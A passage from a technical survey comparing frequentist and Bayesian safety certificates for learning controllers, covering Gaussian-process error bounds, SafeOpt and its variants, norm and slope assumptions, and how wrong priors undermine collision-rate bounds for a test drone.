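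The new bound has a disadvantage for a safe learner because its proofs treat the measured inputs as fixed, whereas Abbasi-Yadkori's result allows each input to depend on earlier measurements. If an engineer picks the next gain after looking at the last clearance, only Abbasi-Yadkori's older, wider bound is proven to hold.

### Noise without a probability distribution

All these frequentist bounds require noise that averages zero. Most also require the noise to be independent, or at least to average zero given the past, although Teutsch and colleagues extend theirs to correlated noise. A faulty sensor that always reads 0.01 too high violates the zero-average requirement. The band would keep shrinking as measurements accumulated and would eventually exclude the true function. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) assumes only a limit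 on the total energy of the noise, the sum of its squared values. The noise may be biased or correlated, and the bound holds with certainty if the energy and norm limits are correct.

They define the upper bound at $x$ as the highest value that any function could take there while staying within the norm limit and explaining the data with permitted noise. This is a search over infinitely many functions, but they show that it reduces to a search over one positive number $s$:

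$$\bar f(x) = \inf_{s>0}\ \big[\mu_s(x)+\beta_s\,\sigma_s(x)\big],$$
$$\beta_s^2 = B^2+\frac{E}{s^2}-\mathbf{y}^{\mathsf T}(K+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

$E$ is the limit on the noise energy, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the GP mean and standard deviation with noise variance $s^2$. The best $s$ can vary between inputs. The last term reduces $\beta_s$ to account for the norm and noise that any explanation of the data requires. Every value of $s$ gives a valid bound, so a controller with little time can stop searching for the best $s$ early and still be safe. An earlier optimal bound assumes a limit on the noise in each measurement. It is tighter under that stronger assumption, but it requires solving a larger optimisation problem to completion.

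Lahr and colleagues tested their bound on 1,000 random functions with a norm of 1, with noise limited to 0.01 per measurement. With few measurements, it was much tighter than Abbasi-Yadkori's 99 percent bound. After a certain number of measurements, Abbasi-Yadkori's bound became tighter because it continued to shrink, while Lahr's stopped improving because the permitted noise energy grows with every measurement. If the noise is a constant bias, averaging many similar measurements cannot remove it.

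### Success rates and costs in a control problem

A narrower band matters only if it lets a controller do something it otherwise could not. Teutsch and colleagues tested this on a system with one state $x$, whose next state is

$$0.5x + u - 1 + f(x),\qquad f(x) = e^{-x^2}\sin(10x).$$

The controller chooses the input $u$ without access to $f$. It has to keep the next state at or above $0.05x$ using an input between $-2.05$ and $2.05$. Within these limits, it tries to keep both the next state and the input small. To be safe, it replaces $f$ with the lower edge of the band. If the band is too wide, no permitted input satisfies the constraint. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states for which the controller finds a permitted input that does.

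Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate. The new bound and Fiedler's weight-based bound had substantially higher rates, even with few measurements. Fiedler's bound was ahead of the new bound by less than 1.1 percent at first, but the new bound was clearly ahead once there were many measurements. After 1,000 measurements, the new bound gave the lowest control costs, close to those of a controller given the exact $f$.

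These results rank the bounds by how much they restrict the controller, but they do not demonstrate a valid certificate. All three bounds assume that $f$ has a norm of at most 1, but its norm under the test's kernel is about 2.4. With a correct limit, every band would be wider and every success rate probably lower. Teutsch and colleagues did not test a Bayesian bound, so their results do not measure the remaining gap between Bayesian and frequentist bounds.

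The same controller also faced sub-exponential noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise and to which the three earlier bounds do not apply. Four others do:

| Bound | What it assumes about the noise | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to sub-exponential noise | Parameters that limit the tails | Above zero throughout, 71.6% at the end |
| New truncation method | Limits on the noise variance and the size of $f$ | 0% after more than 50 measurements |
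| Chowdhury and Gopalan's 2019 truncation method | Limits on the noise variance and the size of $f$ | 0% throughout |
| Variance only | A limit on the noise variance | 0% throughout |

The first four rows share a norm limit and a confidence level, so the differences come from what each bound assumes about the noise and how well it uses that assumption. The tailored bound's uncertainty region was more than 100 times smaller than that of the 2019 method. Knowing the shape of the noise can therefore help more than any prior over $f$, and a frequentist can use that knowledge as readily as a Bayesian.

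### Predicting a trajectory from sampled functions

Controllers often have to plan many steps ahead, and errors in the learned dynamics accumulate over those steps. The usual robust method surrounds the predicted path with a tube and assumes the worst error within the GP band at each step separately. This is overly conservative for the same reason as rectangular robust MDPs, because the worst errors at successive steps may come from different functions, while the real system follows only one.

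*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this excess by drawing whole functions from the GP posterior. The method simulates the planned inputs with each sampled function, then adds a small margin around each simulated path to form a tube. If at least one sample is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the true dynamics everywhere, the union of the tubes contains the real path.

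The method uses a Bayesian posterior to generate samples, but its guarantee does not assume that the true dynamics are a draw from it. It assumes, as a frequentist would, that they have a norm of at most $B$. The samples themselves lie outside the RKHS, which does no harm because they only have to come close to the true function. The required number of samples is

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln\big(1-e^{-(C+\phi(\varepsilon))}\big)}.$$

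$e^{-\phi(\varepsilon)}$ is the probability that a function drawn from the prior stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero everywhere. The constant $C$ accounts for the distance between the true dynamics and the posterior mean, and Prajapat and colleagues bound it with Abbasi-Yadkori's scaling factor. If each sample has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of being close enough, 99 percent confidence requires about 5,300 samples. The required number of samples rises very steeply as the tolerance shrinks, especially for kernels that allow rougher functions.

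In a simulated emergency lane change, the method predicted a car's path over 51 steps, or about three seconds. Prajapat and colleagues used 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples at 99 percent confidence. The predicted region shrank with each increase, and with enough samples it stayed within the track. An earlier robust method, which encloses the possible positions in an ellipsoid at each step, produced an extremely wide region within 14 steps, and over longer horizons the ellipsoids became too large to compute.

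For a pendulum that had to swing upright without exceeding a speed limit, 70 samples were enough for 99.9 percent confidence. Each optimisation step took about 105 milliseconds, roughly seven times the 15-millisecond interval between control inputs. In both examples, Prajapat and colleagues estimated the small-ball probability by counting how many sampled functions stayed close to the posterior mean. The number of samples the certificate relies on is therefore also an estimate, and the stated confidence does not account for its error.

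## Safe exploration when the assumptions behind the bound are guessed

The proven frequentist bands need a norm limit $B$, which people who tune real machines rarely know. SafeOpt is the best-known algorithm that depends on such bands, and Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of it that used a proven bound.

### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the input with the highest value of an unknown function while trying never to test an input whose value is below a threshold $h$. For the drone, this means finding the gain with the most clearance without flying an unsafe one. The engineer supplies at least one safe gain and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the clearance can change with the gain. Each round then has four steps:

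1. Compute the GP band from all flights so far, and keep only the part that agrees with every earlier band.
2. For each gain $x$ already in the safe set, with lower edge $\ell_t(x)$, add every gain $x'$ for which $\ell_t(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ge h$.
3. Mark the safe gains that might be the best one, and those where a good result could enlarge the safe set.
4. Fly the marked gain with the widest band.

If the lower edge of the band on clearance is 2 units above the threshold at some gain, and the clearance changes by at most 10 units per unit of gain, every gain within 0.2 of that one joins the safe set. Gains never leave the set, so one band that is too high can keep an unsafe gain in it for the rest of the run.

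The guarantee depends on the scaling factor $\beta_t$. Published implementations have set it to a constant, 2 in Berkenkamp and colleagues' work on quadrotors and 3 or 4 in later robotics papers. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests this is because the bound in the original SafeOpt analysis has large numerical constants and Chowdhury and Gopalan's improved version is hard to evaluate. A very wide confidence band can also stop the algorithm from testing anything new.

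Using a constant solves these problems, but the proof no longer holds. Several groups have reported good results with constants on real robots, and choosing one by trial and error may be reasonable where a crash only wastes an experiment. SafeOpt is meant for cases where a crash destroys the machine or harms a patient, so the constant can't be tuned that way.

### What goes wrong with a factor of 2

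Fiedler and colleagues tested the constant 2 in two experiments. In the first, they generated 100 functions on the interval from $-2$ to 2, each with a norm of 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function, they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 measurements, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each dataset and checked whether the band contained the whole function. The band failed to contain it in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

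The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 4,454, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. The design probably explains this, because all the measurements lay between 0 and 1, which left three quarters of the interval with none. Far from the data, the band runs from $-2$ to 2, and a function that leaves this range there falls outside the band in every dataset.

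A band of 2 standard deviations differs from a proven one in three ways. It covers one input instead of all of them, covers one moment instead of a whole run, and assumes that the function is a draw from the prior. The formulas from the previous section show how much each difference matters for a 1 percent error, a grid of 1,000 inputs and a run of 20 steps.

| What the band has to cover | Scaling factor |
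|---|---|
| One input at one time, function drawn from the prior | 2.6 |
| 1,000 inputs at one time, function drawn from the prior | 4.8 |
| 1,000 inputs at 20 times, function drawn from the prior | 5.4 |
| All inputs and times, any function with a norm of at most 10 | above 13 |

Repeated use adds little, while the other two differences matter much more.

A factor of 2 would be too small even if the prior were exactly right. A standard formula for how often a smooth random curve crosses a level implies that draws from this prior would leave the band somewhere in well over half of all datasets, which is more often than the test functions did. Using a pointwise band as a uniform one is therefore enough to explain the average failure rate, without any mismatch between the functions and the prior. The mismatch does matter for individual functions, since even a band with a factor of 4.8 does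 not contain the dip of depth 8 from the previous section.

The second experiment ran SafeOpt with the band, a correct Lipschitz constant, and a threshold slightly below each function's average value. On the worst of 100 functions, 28.62 percent of 10,000 runs included an unsafe query. The average over all the functions was 3.95 percent. SafeOpt uses the band only at inputs already in the safe set and relies on the Lipschitz constant beyond them, so most of the band's errors far from the data do not lead to unsafe queries. But a drone has only one clearance function, and an engineer cannot know in advance whether it resembles the worst of the 100.

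### The norm is a guess too

Fiedler and colleagues then ran SafeOpt with Abbasi-Yadkori's factor, which they call Real-β-SafeOpt, at a permitted error of 1 percent. They tested it with norm limits of 10 (correct), 2.5 (too low) and 20 (higher than necessary). The last row of the table shows LoSBO, their alternative that needs no norm limit. Final performance measures how far the function value at the best input found had risen from the threshold towards the true maximum.

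| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm limit 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Norm limit 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With the correct limit, none of the million runs was unsafe, although the certificate allowed 1 percent to be. Because of this excess coverage, almost a third of the runs never started exploring.

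With the limit of 2.5, an average of 0.86 percent of runs were unsafe, below the permitted 1 percent. A Bayesian, who judges the certificate by its average over functions, would have accepted it. On the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, so the frequentist guarantee failed.

Given these results, a defender of Bayesian bounds can reasonably reply that the frequentist certificate avoids a prior but needs an upper limit on the RKHS norm that nobody can check, and that a wrong limit invalidates it just as a wrong prior invalidates a Bayesian one. Fiedler and colleagues largely agree. They reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Formulas that use the function's values at finitely many points give only lower limits. Others describe the norm as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, which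 helps intuition but doesn't give a number for a particular drone.

A very high limit does not solve the problem either, because it stops most runs before they start, as the limit of 20 did. An engineer who has no idea of the true norm also cannot tell whether a given limit is high.

### A slope limit instead of a norm

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) removes the GP from the safety rule. It assumes that the noise in any measurement is at most $E$ and that the function's slope is at most $L$. If a flight at gain $x_t$ gives the measurement $y_t$, the true clearance there is at least $y_t - E$, and at another gain $x$ it is at least $y_t - E - L\,|x-x_t|$. LoSBO adds $x$ to the safe set if this second bound is at least the threshold $h$. For example, if the noise is at most 0.1, the slope is at most 10, and a flight measures 2 units above the threshold, then every gain within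 0.19 of the one flown is safe.

This guarantee involves no probability. If both limits are right, LoSBO never tests an unsafe input. LoSBO still uses the GP to choose which safe gain to fly next, but a bad GP can only slow the search down. Users can therefore adjust $\beta_t$ freely, even during a run. Fiedler and colleagues set it to 2, the value that had failed as a safety margin, and LoSBO found better inputs than SafeOpt did with the correct norm.

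SafeOpt and LoSBO both need a Lipschitz constant, but LoSBO replaces one of SafeOpt's other assumptions with a limit on the noise, which normally distributed noise does not satisfy. LoSBO's rule also uses each measurement separately, so flying the same gain again helps only if the new reading is higher. There is no proof that LoSBO will eventually find the best reachable input, whereas SafeOpt has one under suitable conditions. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, although they never saw one.

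The Lipschitz constant can come from physics or from a detailed simulator. Its meaning is plain enough that an engineer can reason about how much a small change in gain could reduce clearance. It can't be measured on the real machine, because that would mean testing gains before knowing that they are safe. In the experiments, LoSBO's constant came from the true function, with 10 percent added, so the lack of safety violations is not evidence that runs with a guessed constant would be safe.

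### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach is to keep the norm bound but estimate the norm from data. The obvious estimate is the norm of the GP's posterior mean, but this usually approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, and underestimating the norm is dangerous. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) corrects for this by generating many functions that pass through the measurements, up to noise, and behave randomly elsewhere. It averages their norms and adds a Hoeffding margin to account for the limited number of functions. A neural network trained on artificial examples makes a first guess at the norm, which the algorithm raises if it is below this figure.

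In three examples with a true norm of 1, the required limit was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. Unlike a fixed guess, the estimate therefore starts conservative and tightens with data.

The guarantee requires the true norm to be no higher than the average norm of the random functions. The paper acknowledges that some functions violate this, especially when the norm is very large and there are few measurements. A function with a narrow dip between two flights is one example, and it is the case a safety bound most needs to cover. Allowing larger coefficients makes the random functions vary more, but the user again has to decide how much they should vary. The paper also does not prove that the complete algorithm is safe.

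Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, supply that proof by assuming instead that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from one distribution. The algorithm can then report a high quantile of the random norms, much as Brown and Niekum's method reports a quantile of sampled policy losses. With 1,000 random functions and the paper's settings, it can report roughly the 80th largest norm, which gives 99 percent confidence that the true norm is lower with probability at least 90 percent.

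This uncertainty carries over to the safety certificate. The band also has a permitted error of 1 percent, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run is $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 89 percent. A user who wants a 99 percent certificate needs a higher quantile of the random norms, which widens the band.

The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested inputs. A system can be stable at one setting and unstable at a nearly identical one, so the function may change sharply at the edge of the safe region. A single norm for the whole range has to allow for that change everywhere, even where the function is smooth.

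In simulation, the algorithm underestimated the norm for only 2 of 200 functions, although these test functions were sums of kernel bumps, much like the random functions. In another example, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe queries when its assumed limit on the norm was 1 and failed to find the best input when the limit was 25. The new algorithm found the best input without making unsafe queries. It also tuned a real inverted pendulum over 30 trials, none of which were unsafe.

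Nobody can sample from the process that produced the true function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that generating random functions to stand in for that process puts a prior on the function, so "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". They add that guessing a tight norm limit in advance also restricts the function. Both points are fair, but with a correct norm limit the safety guarantee covers every function below that limit, while with a distribution over norms it covers only a stated share of functions and depends on how the user generates the random ones.

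### Learned dynamics and neural networks

SafeOpt becomes impractical beyond about three parameters because it works on a grid. To learn a policy with thousands of parameters, newer algorithms learn a model of the dynamics and use it to search for safe policies. ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) keeps a set of plausible models, those within $\beta_n$ standard deviations of the current estimate. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost stays within the budget under every model in the set. ActSafe first runs the safe policies whose outcomes are most uncertain, which lets it count more policies as safe, and then maximises the reward.

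The proof shows that every episode meets the constraint with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes Gaussian noise, smooth costs and dynamics, a starting set of safe policies, and dynamics with a norm of at most $B$. With GP models, ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring a pendulum and a cart with a pole. A version that planned with only the average model did incur safety costs, so the band helped prevent them.

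GPs are too slow for robots that learn from camera images. The practical version instead trains several neural networks on the same data and treats this ensemble as the set of plausible models. The set contains the true dynamics only if one of the networks is exactly right. Prajapat's method also uses a finite number of sampled models and adds a margin around each to allow for none of them being exactly right, but the proof that justifies the margin is for GPs. If all the networks make the same mistake, they agree with each other and the ensemble understates the uncertainty.

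The image-based agents also needed 200,000 steps of practice during which the experiment did not penalise unsafe behaviour. The researchers compare this practice, which made up less than 5 percent of all the data, to a supervised training period. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the constraints far less than the other algorithms, which is useful, but the theorem guarantees safety from the first episode.

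*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the new policy's next action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, it takes that action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. The "prior" in the title is this cautious policy, not a probability distribution, and the proof assumes that the policy is safe under every model that was plausible at the start.

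The proof obtains the pessimistic estimate by adding a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of each step. The penalty is the model's standard deviation multiplied by

$$\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's upper limit, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $d$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $d = 4$, $\beta_N = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the multiplier is 29,700. A model error of 0.0001, a thousandth of the noise, would then add about 3 to each step's cost, three times the highest cost the step could really have. With a penalty of that size, the cautious policy would be in control nearly all the time until the model was extremely accurate.

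In practice, SOOPER, like ActSafe, replaces the proven band with the spread of predictions from an ensemble of neural networks. Both papers point to methods that recalibrate a network's uncertainty after training. These methods correct the average error rate on recorded data, but the proofs need a band that holds for every state and action at once.

In simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those in training, SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget throughout. On a real remote-controlled car learning to drive around three tyres, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and met the constraint in all five training runs. If those runs are independent trials, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of training runs that would break the constraint is 45 percent. The experiments support SOOPER as a good engineering method but are far too few to replace the calibration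 assumption in its proof.

### A kernel average without a norm limit

A method from September 2026 returns to small, discrete problems and removes the norm from the proof. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a rover on a grid that knows how it moves but not which cells are safe. They estimate each cell's safety by a weighted average of the measurements within a distance $\lambda$. The error is at most

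$$L\lambda + \text{a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate},$$

for all cells and all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first part allows for the change in the safety value over the distance $\lambda$. The rover enters a new cell only if the bound certifies it and a safe way back exists.

The band needs no prior and no norm limit. Unlike LoSBO, it allows unbounded noise, as long as the noise is sub-Gaussian. Updating the estimate takes the same time however much data the rover has, while the time for a GP update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. But the first part of the error never shrinks. With the paper's settings for a grid of 400 cells, the margin is 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 100, and it never falls below 0.08. The method therefore needs more steps than a GP to certify new cells.

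Murali and colleagues tested the method on real terrain data from Mars, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees were unsafe. The method had no violations, while a GP method with its confidence parameter fixed at 4.1 had one. A single violation is weak evidence that the GP band was too narrow. The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe cells against 674 for the GP method, but the grid had only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct cells.

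The slope limit is still the weak point. Murali and colleagues say they used the same settings on Mars as on their randomly generated grids, apparently including $L = 0.08$. If so, they did not derive that limit from the terrain, and the rover's certificate again depended on a guess.

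## How a wrong prior or model breaks a certificate

A frequentist certificate can be invalid if its norm or slope limit is a guess. A Bayesian certificate also depends on a prior, and a simple count of trials is the easiest way to see how a wrong prior undermines the certificate.

### A prior that outweighs the test

Suppose the drone's manufacturer has long experience with reliable aircraft and proposes a Beta(1, 999) prior for the collision rate. This prior has a mean of 0.1 percent and puts 95 percent of its probability below 0.30 percent. But the new drone's true collision rate is 2 percent, and it collides in 2 of its 100 test flights.

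The posterior, Beta(3, 1097), has a 95 percent upper bound of 0.57 percent, which is less than a third of the true rate. It assigns a probability of about 6 in 100 million to rates of 2 percent or more. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for the same record is 6.2 percent.

The credible bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for 2 collisions in 1,099 flights. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding 999 collision-free flights that this drone never made. A drone with a 2 percent collision rate would complete 999 flights in a row without a collision about once in 600 million attempts.

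With this prior, the drone meets a limit of 1 percent before it has flown. It would still meet that limit after 5 collisions in 100 flights, because the bound would be 0.95 percent.

The table shows what happens if testing continues and exactly 2 percent of flights end in a collision. The last column gives the credible bound's coverage when the true collision rate is 2 percent.

| Flights | Collisions | 95% credible bound | Clopper-Pearson bound | Coverage of the credible bound |
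|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.57% | 6.2% | practically 0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.45% | 2.9% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.97% | 2.4% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.04% | 2.2% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.05% | 2.07% | 89% |

The credible bound first reaches the true rate of 2 percent after about 6,400 flights. Even then, it is too low in about half of repeated datasets, because a slightly lucky record pulls it below the true rate. Coverage reaches 90 percent only after about 150,000 flights.

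Recovery is slow because the error from the prior has to become small compared with the posterior standard deviation, which is also shrinking. After $n$ flights with 2 percent collisions, the posterior mean is too low by $19/(1000+n)$, and the standard deviation is roughly $0.14/\sqrt{1000+n}$. The error shrinks faster, but it starts so large that after 150,000 flights it is still about a third of a standard deviation.

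### When priors wash out

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem explains why the two bounds in the table eventually meet. In the form given by Nickl (2014), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, it applies to models with finitely many unknown parameters. With enough data, and under fairly mild conditions, the posterior is approximately

$$\theta \mid D \;\approx\; N\!\left(\hat\theta,\ \frac{1}{n\,I(\theta_0)}\right).$$

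Here $\hat\theta$ is an efficient estimate such as the observed collision rate, $\theta_0$ is the true value, and $I(\theta_0)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one observation gives about the parameter. For a collision rate, $I(\theta_0) = 1/[\theta_0(1-\theta_0)]$. The posterior standard deviation then equals the frequentist standard error, and the prior no longer appears in the formula. The coverage of a 95 percent credible bound approaches 95 percent.

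*Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) lists the conditions. The possible parameter values must form an open set, so the true value cannot lie on its edge. The prior density must be continuous near the true value, and the prior must give the region around that value some probability. If the manufacturer's prior had ruled out rates above 1 percent, no number of flights could have moved the posterior to 2 percent.

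The theorem describes a limit and does not give the number of flights needed. In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, Brunel (2026) proves versions that require a concave log-likelihood and a log-concave prior instead of the usual smoothness conditions. The drone example meets both requirements, yet the effect of its prior still takes 150,000 flights to wear off.

The normal approximation needs many violations, but a safety test of a good system may produce none. After $n$ flights without a violation, the Jeffreys bound is about $1.92/n$ and the uniform-prior bound is about $3.00/n$. More clean flights lower both bounds, but the Jeffreys bound stays 36 percent lower however long the test runs.

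More flights do not restore the Bayesian certificate's coverage at every true rate. Coverage drops to 85 percent with 100 flights, and it still drops that far with a million flights when the true rate is about two in a million. The theorem applies to a fixed true rate as the number of flights grows, so the rates with poor coverage eventually fall below it. A frequentist certificate has to hold at every rate for the number of flights actually made.

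### Functions with infinitely many unknowns

A collision rate is a single number. The drone's clearance function has infinitely many unknown details, and any finite set of flights leaves most of them unobserved. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, study a standard model of this situation. They write the function as a sum of ever finer waves with coefficients $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ and observe each coefficient with noise. In the simplest case, the observations are

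$$X_i = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}Z_i,\qquad \theta_i \sim N\big(0,\ i^{-1-2\alpha}\big),$$

where $Z_i$ is standard normal noise and the second expression is the prior. A larger $\alpha$ makes the fine waves smaller, so the prior expects a smoother function.

If the prior is rougher than the true function, credible sets typically have good coverage, although the estimate is less accurate than it could be. If the prior is too smooth, the sets can be far too small, and coverage can fall to zero. Nobody knows the true smoothness in advance, so statisticians commonly choose the $\alpha$ that makes the observations most probable.

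Szabó and colleagues prove that this method fails completely for some functions. In their example, long runs of coefficients $\theta_i$ that are all zero are followed by runs of large ones. At a given noise level, the data are informative about the coefficients only up to some point. If that point falls at the end of a run of zeros, the function looks smoother than it is, and the method sets $\alpha$ too large. The credible set is then too narrow, and its coverage goes to zero along a sequence of ever larger datasets, even if every set is widened by the same constant factor.

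Such functions are rare in several senses, and all the priors in the family make them unlikely. A Bayesian certificate that only has to be right on average therefore need not hold for them. Szabó and colleagues also show how to exclude them by requiring a "polished tail". A function has a polished tail if, for a fixed $\rho \geq 2$ and beyond some point, each block of coefficients from $\theta_N$ to $\theta_{\rho N}$ accounts for at least a fixed share of the sum of squares of all coefficients from $\theta_N$ onwards. This rules out functions with most of their fine detail beyond a gap in the coefficients. For functions with polished tails, credible sets widened by a suitable constant have good coverage.

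Frequentist methods face the same difficulty. Earlier work had shown that no method can in general give sets that are both valid for functions of every smoothness and as small as possible for each one. Nickl explains that such a set would provide a test of how smooth the function is, and no reliable test exists without restrictions on the function. A frequentist band for the drone's clearance therefore also needs an assumption about unseen detail, such as the norm or slope limits of the previous section.

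Nickl adds that exact coverage can fail even when the smoothness is known. In 1999, David Freedman showed that the distance between the true function and the posterior mean varies differently under the posterior than across repeated datasets. A ball that contains 95 percent of the posterior can therefore have the wrong coverage in the limit. Castillo and Nickl restored exact coverage by measuring distance in a way that gives less weight to fine detail. Their bounds hold for all the coefficients at once 95 percent of the time, but they do not give the band around the function at every input that a safe learner needs.

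### Kernel settings fitted to too little data

Engineers who use Gaussian processes face the same problem when they fit a kernel. The kernel's length scale sets how far apart two gains can be before their clearances become unrelated. Most engineers choose the length scale that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the measurements given that length scale. With few measurements, long and short length scales can explain the data about equally well, so this method may choose one that is too long.

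The band is then too narrow between measurements. In the earlier example, one flight at gain 0 left a posterior standard deviation of 0.63 at gain 0.5. Doubling the length scale reduces that figure to 0.36 without any new data.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, treat the length scales as unknown too. They place a prior on them, compute the posterior, and choose lower and upper limits $\vartheta'$ and $\vartheta''$ that contain the true length scales with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. They then build the band from the standard deviation for the shortest length scales in that range, which grows fastest away from the data:

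$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \;\le\; \gamma\left(\max_{\vartheta'\le\vartheta\le\vartheta''}\sqrt{\beta(\vartheta)} + \frac{2\lVert\mathbf y\rVert_2}{\sigma_n}\right)\sigma_{\vartheta'}(x),\qquad \gamma^2=\prod_i\frac{\vartheta''_i}{\vartheta'_i}.$$

Here, $\sqrt{\beta(\vartheta)}$ is the ordinary Bayesian scaling factor for known length scales, with error probability $\rho$, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The band holds for all inputs with probability $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$.

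The fraction in the formula accounts for the difference between posterior means computed with different length scales. For 100 measurements of about 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it equals 200, while the Bayesian scaling factor for 1,000 gains was 4.8. Capone and colleagues allow a smaller value for engineers who find that the means barely differ. In their experiments, Capone and colleagues dropped the proven factor and set $\beta$ to 2 for every method, which by their formula gives a band of 1.41 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Even with a perfectly specified GP, about 16 percent of individual function values would fall outside this band.

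The table shows the share of held-out test points that fall outside the band. The fully Bayesian GP averages its predictions over the possible kernel settings, while the ordinary GP uses only the best-fitting settings.

| Data and number of training points | Ordinary GP | Fully Bayesian GP | Capone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
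| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine quality, 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 97% | not tested | 1% |

On the robot-arm data, the ordinary GP's band missed almost every test point, and training on more than ten times as many points hardly helped. Averaging over the settings also left most points outside the band. The new method estimated uncertainty much more accurately, but on the house-price data its miss rate rose from 19 to 35 percent as the training set grew, which is too high for the band to serve as a certificate.

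Capone and colleagues also simulated a one-link robot arm with a controller trained on ten measurements. In 100 runs from random starting positions, their controller kept the tracking error within the desired limit, while controllers based on the other two GPs did not.

The new band still depends on a prior over length scales and on the marginal likelihood. A clearance function that looks smooth at the tested gains but changes sharply between them could make this likelihood misleading too, much as the gaps do in Szabó and colleagues' example.

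### Detecting a prior-data conflict

The first drone's two collisions should have made the inspector suspicious of the manufacturer's prior. Statisticians call a mismatch between the prior and the data a prior-data conflict. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) distinguishes this from a wrong likelihood. If the likelihood is wrong, no parameter value explains the data well, whereas in a prior-data conflict some values do, but the prior gives them almost no probability. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) therefore recommends checking the likelihood before the prior.

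The standard check of a prior asks how surprising the data would be if the prior were right. Before the test, the prior and the likelihood together give a probability $m(t)$ to every possible number of collisions $t$. For an observed count $k$, the check adds up the probabilities of all counts that are no more likely than $k$:

$$p = \sum_{t:\ m(t)\le m(k)} m(t).$$

Under the Beta(1, 999) prior, higher counts are always less likely, so $p$ is the probability of two or more collisions in 100 flights:

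$$p=\frac{100\times 99}{1099\times 1098}=0.8\%.$$

A common threshold is 5 percent, so the drone's 0.8 percent is a clear warning. The same threshold is the default in *bayprior* (2026), a software package for preparing priors and reporting them to regulators. In its example, a clinical trial has 18 responses among 40 patients and a $p$ of 0.50, so the software reports no conflict.

The check often gives no such warning in a test this small. If the true collision rate is 2 percent, the drone has a 40 percent chance of at most one collision in 100 flights. One collision gives a $p$ of 9 percent, which passes the check, and a credible bound of 0.43 percent. The inspector would then report a passed check and a bound about a fifth of the true rate.

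More flights make the check much more sensitive. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) explains that, as data accumulate, the check comes to measure whether the true value lies in a region of low prior probability. For the drone, $p$ would eventually approach the prior probability of a rate above 2 percent, about two in a billion. But a very large dataset may overwhelm the prior, and *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) notes that a conflict then needs no response.

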